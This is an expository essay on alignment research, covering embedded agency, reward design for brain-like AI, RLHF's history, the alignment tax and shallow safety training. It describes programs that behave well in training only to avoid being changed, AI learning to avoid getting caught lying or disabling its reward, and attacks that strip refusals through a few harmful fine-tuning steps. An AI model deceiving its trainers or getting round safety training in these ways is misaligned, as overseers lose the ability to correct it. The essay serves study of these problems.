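To choose well, an agent has to work out what would happen if it acted differently. AIXI can do this because it treats its action as an input from outside. An embedded agent's action is one more fact about the world, and the agent may be able to predict it. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10, and already knows that it will take the $5. The probability of getting rich given that it takes the $10 is then

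$$P(\text{rich}\mid\text{takes \$10})=\frac{P(\text{rich and takes \$10})}{P(\text{takes \$10})}=\frac{0}{0}$$

which has no value.

An agent that reasons by logical proof can do even worse. Suppose it looks for a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", and takes the $5 if it finds one. Once it takes the $5, the first half of the statement is true, and so is the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the statement would therefore lead the agent to make it true, and the agent can prove this too. By Löb's theorem, if an agent can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, and more thought doesn't correct the mistake because the reasoning is valid.

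This agent is incompetent because it wants money but takes the smaller amount. The same gap in the theory matters for safety, because safeguards often compare what happens if a system acts with what happens if it doesn't. Bengio's guardrail is one such safeguard. If its predictor were certain that the guardrail would withhold an answer, the risk of harm given release would be 0/0, which is undefined.

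One remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random, so that it learns from experience what each action leads to. But a random act can have different consequences from a habit. For example, an employer who is an excellent judge of character would not hire a security guard who habitually steals, but might never foresee a single random theft. A guard could therefore wrongly conclude from one random theft that habitual stealing pays.

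### Modelling a larger world

AIXI begins with every world that a computer could simulate and rules out those that conflict with what it observes. An embedded agent can't hold even one complete model of its world, because the model would have to include the agent itself. The truth is therefore missing from its hypotheses. The agent can still predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of things it can't observe directly may be badly wrong.

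This is also a safety problem, because people's goals are among the things a machine can't observe directly. An assistance game fails in the same way when the designers leave the true goal out of the set of goals the machine considers possible. A related problem occurs when a machine improves its model of the world and the new model no longer contains the things its goal refers to. For example, if it replaces a model of people and houses with a model of atoms, it has to work out which atoms make up the people before it can protect them.

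### Building a successor

An agent that can improve itself has to make sure that the improved version still pursues its goals, and people who build AI have much the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between the two, because to an embedded agent its future self is just another part of the world. This is MIRI's strongest case for treating AI safety and AI design as one subject, because if an agent becomes more intelligent but loses its goal, the improvement has failed by the agent's own standard.

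The agent can't check a smarter successor by predicting everything it will do, because the successor is meant to think of things the agent can't. The agent has to trust the successor's reasoning in general, and Löb's theorem again makes this difficult. An agent that trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning ends up with contradictory beliefs, while one that does so without any grounds can put off a task forever, because it always expects to do it later.

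A successor can also do damage by pursuing the stated goal too hard, since the stated goal is usually only an approximation of the real one. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a partial remedy called quantilization. The designers start with a range of ordinary actions for which the stated goal is off by no more than c on average. The machine ranks these actions by the stated goal and picks one at random from the top fraction f. In the worst case, all the error lies in that top fraction, so

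$$\text{average overestimate}\le\frac{c}{f}$$

If c is 1 point, a machine that picks from the top half overestimates its actions by at most 2 points on average. If it picks from the top 1 percent, the limit rises to 100 points. Shrinking this fraction makes the machine optimize harder but also makes it more dangerous, so a developer who keeps shrinking it for better performance may see steady gains until a sudden failure. A quantilizing machine also has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize.

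### Parts with goals of their own

Intelligence has to come from simpler parts, and a part may pursue its own task at the expense of the whole. For example, a house-building machine might contain a part that plans staircases. If that part improves the stairs at the expense of everything else, the house will be bad. Designers may be able to prevent this if they write every part by hand, but machine learning searches for programs that perform well, and it may find one with a goal of its own. The usual example is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people, who want many other things and sometimes use contraception.

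A program of this kind might behave well in training only so that training doesn't change it. Demski and Garrabrant use a simple model to show how little testing can prove about such a program. Suppose that a safe program prints only 1s, while a dangerous one prints 1s for a while and then a 0. The longest possible wait for the first 0 among programs of a given length grows with that length faster than any function a computer can calculate, and so does the average wait. A tester who can't read the program would therefore have to watch it for an impractically long time to be sure that it was safe. However, a trained network is not a program picked at random, and researchers can study some of what happens inside it, so the problem is probably less hopeless in practice than this model suggests.

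### Logical induction

MIRI made its clearest mathematical progress on one part of the modelling problem, uncertainty about logic. An embedded agent has to act before it has worked out everything that follows from what it knows, and ordinary probability theory does not allow for this. The theory requires a reasoner to be at least as confident in a statement's consequences as in the statement itself. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, because a mathematical truth follows from any statement, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a reasoner who has not calculated the digit should give a 7 a probability of about 10 percent.

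*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats such probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 percent. A slow process settles the bets by proving theorems one after another. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount, counting only traders whose strategies a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time).

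For example, suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 15 cents for all large n. A trader could sell one share, wait until someone calculated the digit, and then sell another. On average the trader would receive 15 cents a share and pay out 10. After 1,000 sales the profit would be about $50, and it would keep growing. A logical inductor allows no such opportunity, so its price has to settle near 10 cents. The same argument applies to other patterns that a fast strategy could exploit. If a program only produces outputs in a certain range, a logical inductor learns to assign high probability to that range, often long before it could check each output.

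Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this standard. It simulates a growing collection of traders and each day looks for prices at which their combined trades can earn almost nothing. They proved that its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. It also learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

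An agent needs to trust future beliefs before it can trust a successor, but the successor's goals matter too, and the theory doesn't cover goals. A logical inductor does not choose actions, or even decide which questions to think about, and it could be equally useful to a doctor and a poisoner. In this respect, MIRI's result fits the orthogonality thesis better than it fits the hope for a single theory. The algorithm is also very inefficient, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with only weak bounds on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

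### Whether the theory has to come first

Demski and Garrabrant don't expect future AI systems to cause harm by being bad at the $5 and $10 problem, and they don't directly connect most of their research problems to particular failures. They compare agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. They worry that developers will build powerful systems with confused ideas of what an agent is. Although they treat competence and safety as one subject, they think work on more capable systems is unlikely to clear up this confusion by default.

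They also concede in a footnote that evolution produced human brains by brute-force search, which required no understanding of any of this. Machine learning also relies heavily on trial and error. Reflection AI, for instance, settled on Beam's pretraining recipe by testing changes on smaller models and keeping those that worked, which did not require a theory of agents. So developers can apparently build fairly competent systems without the theory, but they might still need it to understand what they have built or to know whether they can trust it.

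Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, argues for working on systems like those that companies are already building. Powerful AI may well come from larger versions of known techniques, and people would then need a way to align those larger systems. Researchers can also test their ideas on current systems, whereas a theory of ideal agents gets little feedback from experiments. And if every attempt to align such systems fails, that would be a good reason not to build more powerful ones.

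MIRI's problems can reappear in this practical work. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018 to make a weak agent more capable by having many copies of it divide up a hard problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the copies would need to do this without setting off a search that produces something dangerous, which is the problem of misaligned parts. But an engineer could find this problem, and perhaps fix it, without a general theory of agents.

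Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, would start with the theory. Much research that helps alignment also helps capabilities, so Kosoy prefers to begin with the parts of a theory of agents that don't immediately allow anyone to build an agent, and to leave the more dangerous parts until last. Deep learning might also turn out to be the wrong route, in which case it would be better to design a different kind of AI based on a better understanding.

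This order of work was more attractive when nobody could build capable agents. Companies now can, and they are adding the dangerous parts whether or not the theory is ready. Kosoy accepts that unless efforts to pause AI are hugely successful, theorists may have to make their work applicable quite soon instead of following this order.

### MIRI's change of course

MIRI's leaders came to think that the theory would arrive too late. They had already abandoned a separate research effort, begun in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that this effort had "largely failed", according to MIRI's 2024 strategy update. MIRI went on supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale.

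MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) reported a broader change of strategy. The institute had become increasingly pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team, but they no longer expected significant results soon enough because AI capabilities had advanced so fast. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month.

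A reader of MIRI's newsletter was puzzled that it would stop supporting research on the problems people would need to solve during a pause, since a pause is useful only if people use the extra time. MIRI (2024) explained in a footnote to its strategy update that Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability, which may be part of the reason. They would rather find ways to make people more intelligent first. The reader had anticipated this reply and thought that more intelligent people would still want as much earlier work as possible. That seems right, at least if the research is cheap and doesn't help anyone build dangerous systems in the meantime.

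Neither of MIRI's reasons implies that agent design and alignment are separate subjects. Soares and Yudkowsky thought the research was too slow and too hard, not that it was about the wrong thing. But companies can build capable systems without a theory of agents, so they have little reason to wait for one, and anyone who wants the theory has to develop it separately.

### Reward functions for a brain-like AI

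Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the research organisation Astera, studies how to align a future AI that learns in roughly the way a human brain does, instead of seeking a theory of all agents. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* outlines his picture of the brain as two interacting systems. One learns from experience. The other is mostly fixed by evolution and supplies the rewards that shape the learning, so that pain is bad and food is good when you're hungry. A brain-like AI would have a reward function in place of the second system, and its programmers could write that function however they liked.

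Byrnes complains that hardly anyone studies what the reward function should be. A 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning might have a few paragraphs on what to reward, with the rest on how to maximise it. He thinks capability research can neglect this question because a fairly simple reward function would be enough to produce an AI far more capable than people, though it would be misaligned. Safety research can't neglect the learning system in the same way, because the effect of a reward depends on how the system learns from it.

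For example, programmers might punish an AI whenever they catch it lying, but they can't punish the lies they miss. Byrnes (2025) points out in *Reward Function Design* that the AI may then learn not to get caught. One possible solution is to base the reward on what the AI is thinking as well as what it does.

Even a perfect reward function would not determine the AI's goals. An agent of this type learns to predict rewards and judges its plans by those predictions, which can be wrong in new situations. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug because their learned judgement is against it, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some people even take medicine that blocks the reward. This is wise in a person, but if an AI did the same, programmers could write the reward function they wanted and get an agent that disabled it. AlphaZero's rewards of +1 and −1 therefore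 make goals look easier to set than they would be in an agent that can foresee changes to its own rewards.

Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that such an AI would be ruthless by default, because reinforcement learning and planning search for whatever actions best achieve an objective. The objective "it's good if the human is happy" could lead it to drug the human by force. Language models, by contrast, learn mainly by imitating people, most of whom are not ruthless. On this account, the danger comes from the AI's design rather than from intelligence itself.

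Byrnes (2026) says that people also learn from rewards, and that many of them are kind. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he looks for the parts of the human reward system that might explain this. One, which he calls Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy. A powerful AI with only this reward could strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Another, Approval Reward, makes it pleasant to imagine that people we admire think well of us, which leads to pride in being honest and helpful. He hopes that a mixture of the two would restrain the AI.

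Byrnes has no settled answer to several of the difficulties. The AI might extend its sympathy to teddy bears, or withhold it from people. Human honesty may also depend on the risk of getting caught, which an AI much more powerful than everyone around it would not face. A commenter on his 2025 essay doubted more generally that any single reward would stay safe if a very capable system pushed hard enough to maximise it. Byrnes also doubts that assistance games would be compatible with a brain-like AI.

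Byrnes's proposal matters most if future AI learns as he expects. In February 2026 he argued that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and so can't go far beyond what people have written. He defended the first claim again in July in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. A commenter on the February essay doubted both claims, arguing that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training and that a good enough imitation of people would include their ability to invent things. If reinforcement learning contributes more than Byrnes allows, his argument about ruthlessness would also apply to language models. The commenter also suggested, more hopefully, that a model that begins by imitating people might keep human-like goals even as reinforcement learning makes it better at achieving them.

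## Learning from human feedback: a safety method that became a product method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lets developers train an AI without writing the reward function that Byrnes wants more people to study. Instead, a second network learns a reward function from people's judgements of the AI's behaviour. Researchers who worried about misaligned AI developed the method, and companies adopted it because it made language models far more useful. People who worry about misalignment still disagree about whether this was good for safety.

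### How RLHF works

A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of a robot's joints. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips using about an hour of human time. A human judge watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair.

A neural network called the reward model learned to predict these choices by giving every clip a score. If clips A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

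$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

For example, if A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person chooses A is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 percent. Each time a person makes a choice, training adjusts the scores to make that choice more probable. Choosing B would change the scores about 2.7 times as much as choosing A, because B was the less likely choice. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73 percent. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with a gap of 1 corresponding to about 174 Elo points.

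The robot then learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the rewards. The reward model could score any number of clips, so people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the robot did.

Language models usually need two additions. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns to imitate good responses that people have written. During reinforcement learning, it pays a penalty for drifting away from that starting model. For a response y to a prompt x, training maximises the average of

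$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model now gives this response, π₀ is the probability that the starting model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give two responses, which score 2 and 1. When β is 1, the best strategy is to give the higher-scoring response 73 percent of the time. When β is 0.1, it is to give that response more than 99.99 percent of the time, even though many people would have preferred the other.

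The penalty is needed because the reward model has seen only certain kinds of response, and its scores become less reliable as the language model moves away from them. Without a penalty, the language model might find odd responses that score well but people would dislike. Christiano and colleagues addressed this problem by collecting new comparisons while the robot was learning, so that people could reject high-scoring but unwanted behavior as it appeared.

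### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano and colleagues gave safety as one reason for their work. Like Russell, they worried about machines that pursue badly stated objectives, and they described their method as a special case of an assistance game, one in which the human can only state preferences.

Christiano also wanted, in the longer term, to train AI systems on tasks too hard for one person to judge, for example by having AI systems help the judges or debate each other. All such schemes involve learning from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. He tried RLHF on a small language model that year, but the results were not good enough for him to continue. An OpenAI team finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019.

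OpenAI then applied the method to its language model GPT-3, which could continue almost any text but often ignored instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good responses for GPT-3 to imitate. For each of many other prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so the reward model could learn a lot from each prompt.

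The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

The gains in safety were more mixed. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when asked to be toxic it was much more so. It also did no better on tests of social bias. InstructGPT had mainly learned to follow instructions, including harmful ones. This is less surprising given that Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when they judged responses for training, and to put truthfulness and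 harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

RLHF also made the model worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension, translation from French and choosing a plausible ending for a passage. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these declines by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 at choosing endings but still did worse at translation and reading comprehension. A stronger drift penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

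In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a related model trained for conversation and free for anyone to use. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, making it the fastest-growing consumer application they knew of.

### What developers use now

Human comparisons cost money, and people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. Developers have since found other sources of reward. The philosopher Leonard Dung describes an early example, Anthropic's constitutional AI, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*. A language model criticises and rewrites its own responses according to a written list of principles, and learns from the improved versions. A model then takes over the contractors' job of choosing between responses.

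For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace both kinds of judge with a program that checks whether the final answer is right or whether the code passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used rewards based on such checks to train R1, a model released in January 2025 that reasons at length before it answers. It then added another round of reinforcement learning to make R1 more helpful and harmless, according to *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Reflection AI divided the work similarly between the two teachers it trained for Beam.

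Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, combine both kinds of reward in one training run. Their model trains on problems with checkable answers and on harmful requests, and another language model grades how it handles the requests. The grader checks whether the reasoning recognises the danger, whether the reasoning or the answer contains anything harmful, whether the two are consistent, and whether the refusal offers a useful alternative. These grades can't be verified the way a sum can, although Sun and colleagues call all the rewards "verifiable". People still choose the grading criteria, but they no longer compare the responses themselves.

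### Whether RLHF sped up AI

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became famous. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the simple solution and seen how it fails. Critics charged that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF had little effect on profits at the time, since imitating good responses worked nearly as well, and that safety researchers were too few to contribute much to overall progress.

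Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was baffled by this. As far as he could tell, RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was built for conversation, was easy to use, and reached a public that had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought a version trained only to imitate good dialogues would have had much the same effect. OpenAI had recently released one model trained by imitating highly rated responses and another trained by RLHF, and in the comparisons Christiano had seen, the difference was real but modest. The results for InstructGPT were similar. Contractors preferred it about 73 percent of the time to a model trained only to imitate written responses, a clear advantage but smaller than its 85 percent against GPT-3.

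Habryka replied that average quality is the wrong measure. Earlier chatbots had failed commercially because they said embarrassing things, and he thought RLHF was much better at preventing this. He later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for its hostile behaviour in February 2023. One observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and if so, Sydney showed how poor the next best method was. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that even older models without RLHF did not. A guess about one product can't settle the matter, but Habryka is right that a company may care more about a model's worst responses than about its average ones.

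They also disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano was sure that someone would have done so once it mattered commercially. He believed that the OpenAI researcher John Schulman, whose team he credited with ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if convinced that it was a commercial breakthrough. He wanted to see an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano. Anthropic had an RLHF team, but many of the company's staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind had used RLHF for a chatbot called Sparrow, but some of its researchers had worked on the 2017 paper with Christiano. DeepSeek's later use of reinforcement learning suggests that companies would have developed something similar, but by then they had seen from ChatGPT how popular a language model could be.

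Another commenter argued that Christiano's defence undermined itself, because if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work achieved nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters. This is true, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano found this totally unreasonable until he learned how broadly Habryka defined investment. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion 2 to 5 percent of it, and Christiano said he could probably agree to that. A third participant thought the total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them, which would make $10 billion 20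 percent of the total.

The disagreement was then mostly about the effect of the new investment. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly into building human-level AI. He was more worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, which would make regulation harder.

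Christiano's estimate of his own contribution was smaller still. He guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. Three tenths of a percent of four years is about four days. Neither he nor Habryka quantified how much safety research had gained in return, so their estimates can't show whether RLHF was worth it.

Some critics also argued that RLHF hides problems instead of solving them. It trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad to a judge, which can leave bad behaviour that looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a model fooling its judges. That seems right for researchers looking for such examples. But once a model has been trained to satisfy one kind of judge, a company can't use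 that kind of judge as an independent test of the finished product.

### The alignment tax

If aligning a system makes it slower, weaker or more expensive, developers have a reason not to align it. AI researchers call this disadvantage the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a talk Christiano gave in August 2019, in which he credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

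Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, divides the burden of aligning a model into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is the ability the model loses, the development tax is the money and effort that alignment takes, and the time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. He suggests measuring lost performance by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. For example, if it has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent.

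InstructGPT took relatively few resources to develop. Fine-tuning it used less than 2 percent as much computing as pretraining GPT-3. Leike guessed that its total development cost, including staff and contractors, was 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's. The first version took about nine months, but OpenAI could later repeat the process in three.

Leike expects even a 10 percent performance tax to be too much in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a less aligned model. The tax matters less if a company uses the model internally for alignment research. If that research would otherwise cost 1 percent as much as developing the next model, a 1,000 percent tax would raise the cost to 11 percent, which the company could still afford.

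### Whether the tax can be negative

Customers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, so alignment seems to have improved the product on their prompts. A 2024 essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, generalises from this to argue that researchers should look for methods that make systems both safer and more capable, because companies will adopt them even if they don't care about safety. Its main example is RLHF, and it quotes a 2022 Anthropic study in which RLHF improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion weights. The essay also describes a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, about 65 percent of whom rejected the idea that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive.

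A reader of the essay objected that RLHF teaches several things at once. If the judges rewarded only helpfulness and not harmlessness, the model would probably be even more useful, since users often complain about refusals. I don't think the example of GPT-3 answers this objection, because comparing an RLHF model with a raw pretrained one attributes all of RLHF's effects to safety.

A fairer test compares two models trained for helpfulness, only one of which is also trained to be harmless. By that test, the tax could be positive even when RLHF as a whole improves the model. Another reader pointed out that a negative tax on today's methods would not make a safe superhuman system easier to build than a dangerous one. A third said that RLHF encourages companies to build more AI by making it more valuable. People can also use RLHF to train better spambots, which is probably easier than using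 it to train a model that catches them.

### Evidence from reasoning models

Reasoning models provide a cleaner test because developers often add safety training after the model has acquired its skills. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. In one version, the responses were short refusals with almost no reasoning, and in the other, they included long chains of reasoning. The researchers then measured accuracy on three math and science tests.

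| Model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning model, then short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning model, then long safety reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe but worse at reasoning than it had been before reasoning training. The longer responses lowered accuracy by only 7 points but left the model answering almost a third of harmful requests. The table also shows that reasoning training had made the model less safe, more than tripling the share of harmful answers. With another model, the longer responses lowered accuracy on the science test by 8 points and did not reduce harmful answers.

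Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training comes last. Later work suggests that much of it comes from the choice of training data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes the trade-off to safety examples written by other models or by people, which pull the model away from its own way of reasoning. Rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own outputs improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent for the short refusals and 21.2 percent for another dataset, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while the model stayed about as safe. The model lost more accuracy when the examples were further from its own style.

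Sun and colleagues change the training algorithm instead. They define the safety tax as

$$T=\max\left(0,\;J(\theta_0)-J(\theta)\right)$$

where J(θ₀) is the model's average score on reasoning problems before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterwards. At each step of training, their algorithm works out which change to the weights would most improve safety and which would most improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would damage reasoning. For example, if the safety change is 2 units in a direction that doesn't affect reasoning and 1 unit in a direction that harms it, the algorithm keeps the 2 units and drops the 1. They report better safety with no loss of general reasoning on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights.

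This is good evidence that the tax is not fixed. But the guarantee is only approximate, since it ignores effects that become important when the steps are large. The definition of the tax also compares the model with its own starting point. The model practises reasoning problems during safety training, so it could match its old score and still reason less well than a model that had spent all of that training on such problems. The formula also counts any improvement as zero, so it can't show a negative tax.

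Besides losing accuracy, aligned models can give less varied responses and become worse at judging how likely they are to be right, according to studies cited in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026). The loss of variety comes partly from the training objective, as in the example where a weak penalty made the model give the same one of two responses almost every time. Other methods seem to have smaller side effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding safety material to pretraining had only a marginal effect on capabilities.

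 Since studies measure such different losses, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety, usefulness and people's preferences together instead of assuming that a tax must exist.

### Value judgements in claims about alignment

Any measurement of the alignment tax has to count some changes as gains in alignment and others as losses of capability. Dung points out that RLHF blurs this distinction, because it also raises scores on tests of cognitive performance. He adds that calling a system aligned is partly a value judgement, which makes it a "mixed claim", a term from the philosophy of science for an empirical claim whose concepts contain a judgement about what is good. Another example is the claim that RLHF makes models more helpful. Someone who thinks long, demanding answers help people more than they realise could look at the same ratings and conclude that RLHF works less well than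 it seems to.

Huang and colleagues include a request for the Spanish version of an English swear word among the test questions they use to illustrate harmful requests. They treat a correct answer as a violation of the safety rules. A translator would probably treat a refusal as a loss of capability, and would therefore find a greater loss in the same results.

Alignment researchers could reply that they only study how to give a system a chosen set of values, and leave the choice to others. Their results would then be conditional, such as "if harmlessness means what these contractors think it means, this method increases it". Dung accepts that researchers might be able to write this way but says they usually don't. None of the abstracts of the experimental studies he discusses identifies the study's assumptions as ethical ones. He wants researchers to state these assumptions openly and outsiders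 to examine them, for example in panels of ordinary citizens.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of OpenAI's researchers, its customers, and its contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also noted that a customer might want a model that keeps users on its platform for as long as possible, which the users might not want.

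Dung's argument weakens the claim that safety is simply part of making a good product, because if so, the company selling the product decides what "good" means. The argument doesn't make alignment a matter of opinion, though. Once people agree on what counts as harm, whether a method reduces it is a factual question.

### Whether safety research needs the most capable models

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If so, a company that wants to do good safety research has a reason to build such models.

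The history of RLHF gives this some support. Christiano's first attempt with a language model failed because the model was too weak. He later admitted he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundredth of the size they needed. Anthropic's 2022 study would have reached the wrong conclusion about the alignment tax if it had used only small models. But Christiano and colleagues invented RLHF with video games and simulated robots, and Huang and colleagues found the safety tax in models that anyone could download.

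The argument against his work that Christiano found most compelling was that many follow-up methods didn't work until models improved, so researchers could have studied something else while others improved the models.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of mental work. They accept for the sake of argument that alignment research depends on capable models, since results from weaker systems may not apply to AGI and capable systems could do some of the research. But they deny that this is a reason to hurry. If a race doubles the speed of development, each generation of models is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it before a more dangerous one arrives.

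Suppose 500 safety researchers would normally have a year to work on each generation of AI systems. If development went twice as fast, they would have six months, and would do 250 researcher-years of work instead of 500. To do the same amount of work, they would need twice as many people, or tools that made them twice as productive. A race might attract more money for safety, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to push both people and AI systems towards capabilities work instead.

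This answers the claim that safety research is a reason to race, but not the claim that safety researchers need access to the best models. A developer that slows down alone may leave its researchers studying weaker systems than its competitors are selling. Christiano also argued that holding back now could lead to faster progress later. If companies are already spending close to what they can afford, none of them can suddenly build a much larger model by spending ten times as much. His point is strongest if the slowdown is temporary and companies use the delay to save up for a bigger jump in model size.

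Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that much safety research is useful only if developers can stop. A test for dangerous capabilities can show that the next model is unsafe to release, but the result does little good if the company thinks it will lose the race by waiting.

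## Safety in the training data or after training

Developers use RLHF and other post-training methods to try to make a model safe after it has learned most of what it knows. They can also start earlier, by changing the text it learns from in pretraining. Since 2025, several groups have trained similar models both ways and measured how much of the safety survived further training. These experiments are the most direct test so far of whether safety lasts longer when it is built in during pretraining than when it is added afterward.

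### Shallow safety training

Much of the interest in safety methods used before post-training comes from a finding by Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024). In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, they reported that post-training mostly changed the first few words of a model's answers. They gave 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, and 96 percent of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made that version begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful share fell to 2 percent.

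To see where the two versions differed, they compared them at each position k of a harmful answer, using a measure called KL divergence:

$$D_k=\sum_v \pi_{\text{safe}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)}$$

The sum covers every possible next token v, and the two π's are the probabilities the model gives v with and without safety training. If safety training changes nothing at position k, D_k is 0. If it raises the chance of a refusing word from 10 to 96 percent, D_k is about 2 (treating all other words as a single word). In the tested models, D_k was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that.

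Post-training does little to change a model's answers beyond the first few words. People who write example answers don't start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only what the model itself produces, so a model that reliably opens with a refusal is almost never trained to recover from a bad start. A refusal that depends on a few words is easily lost. A handful of training steps on harmful examples raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

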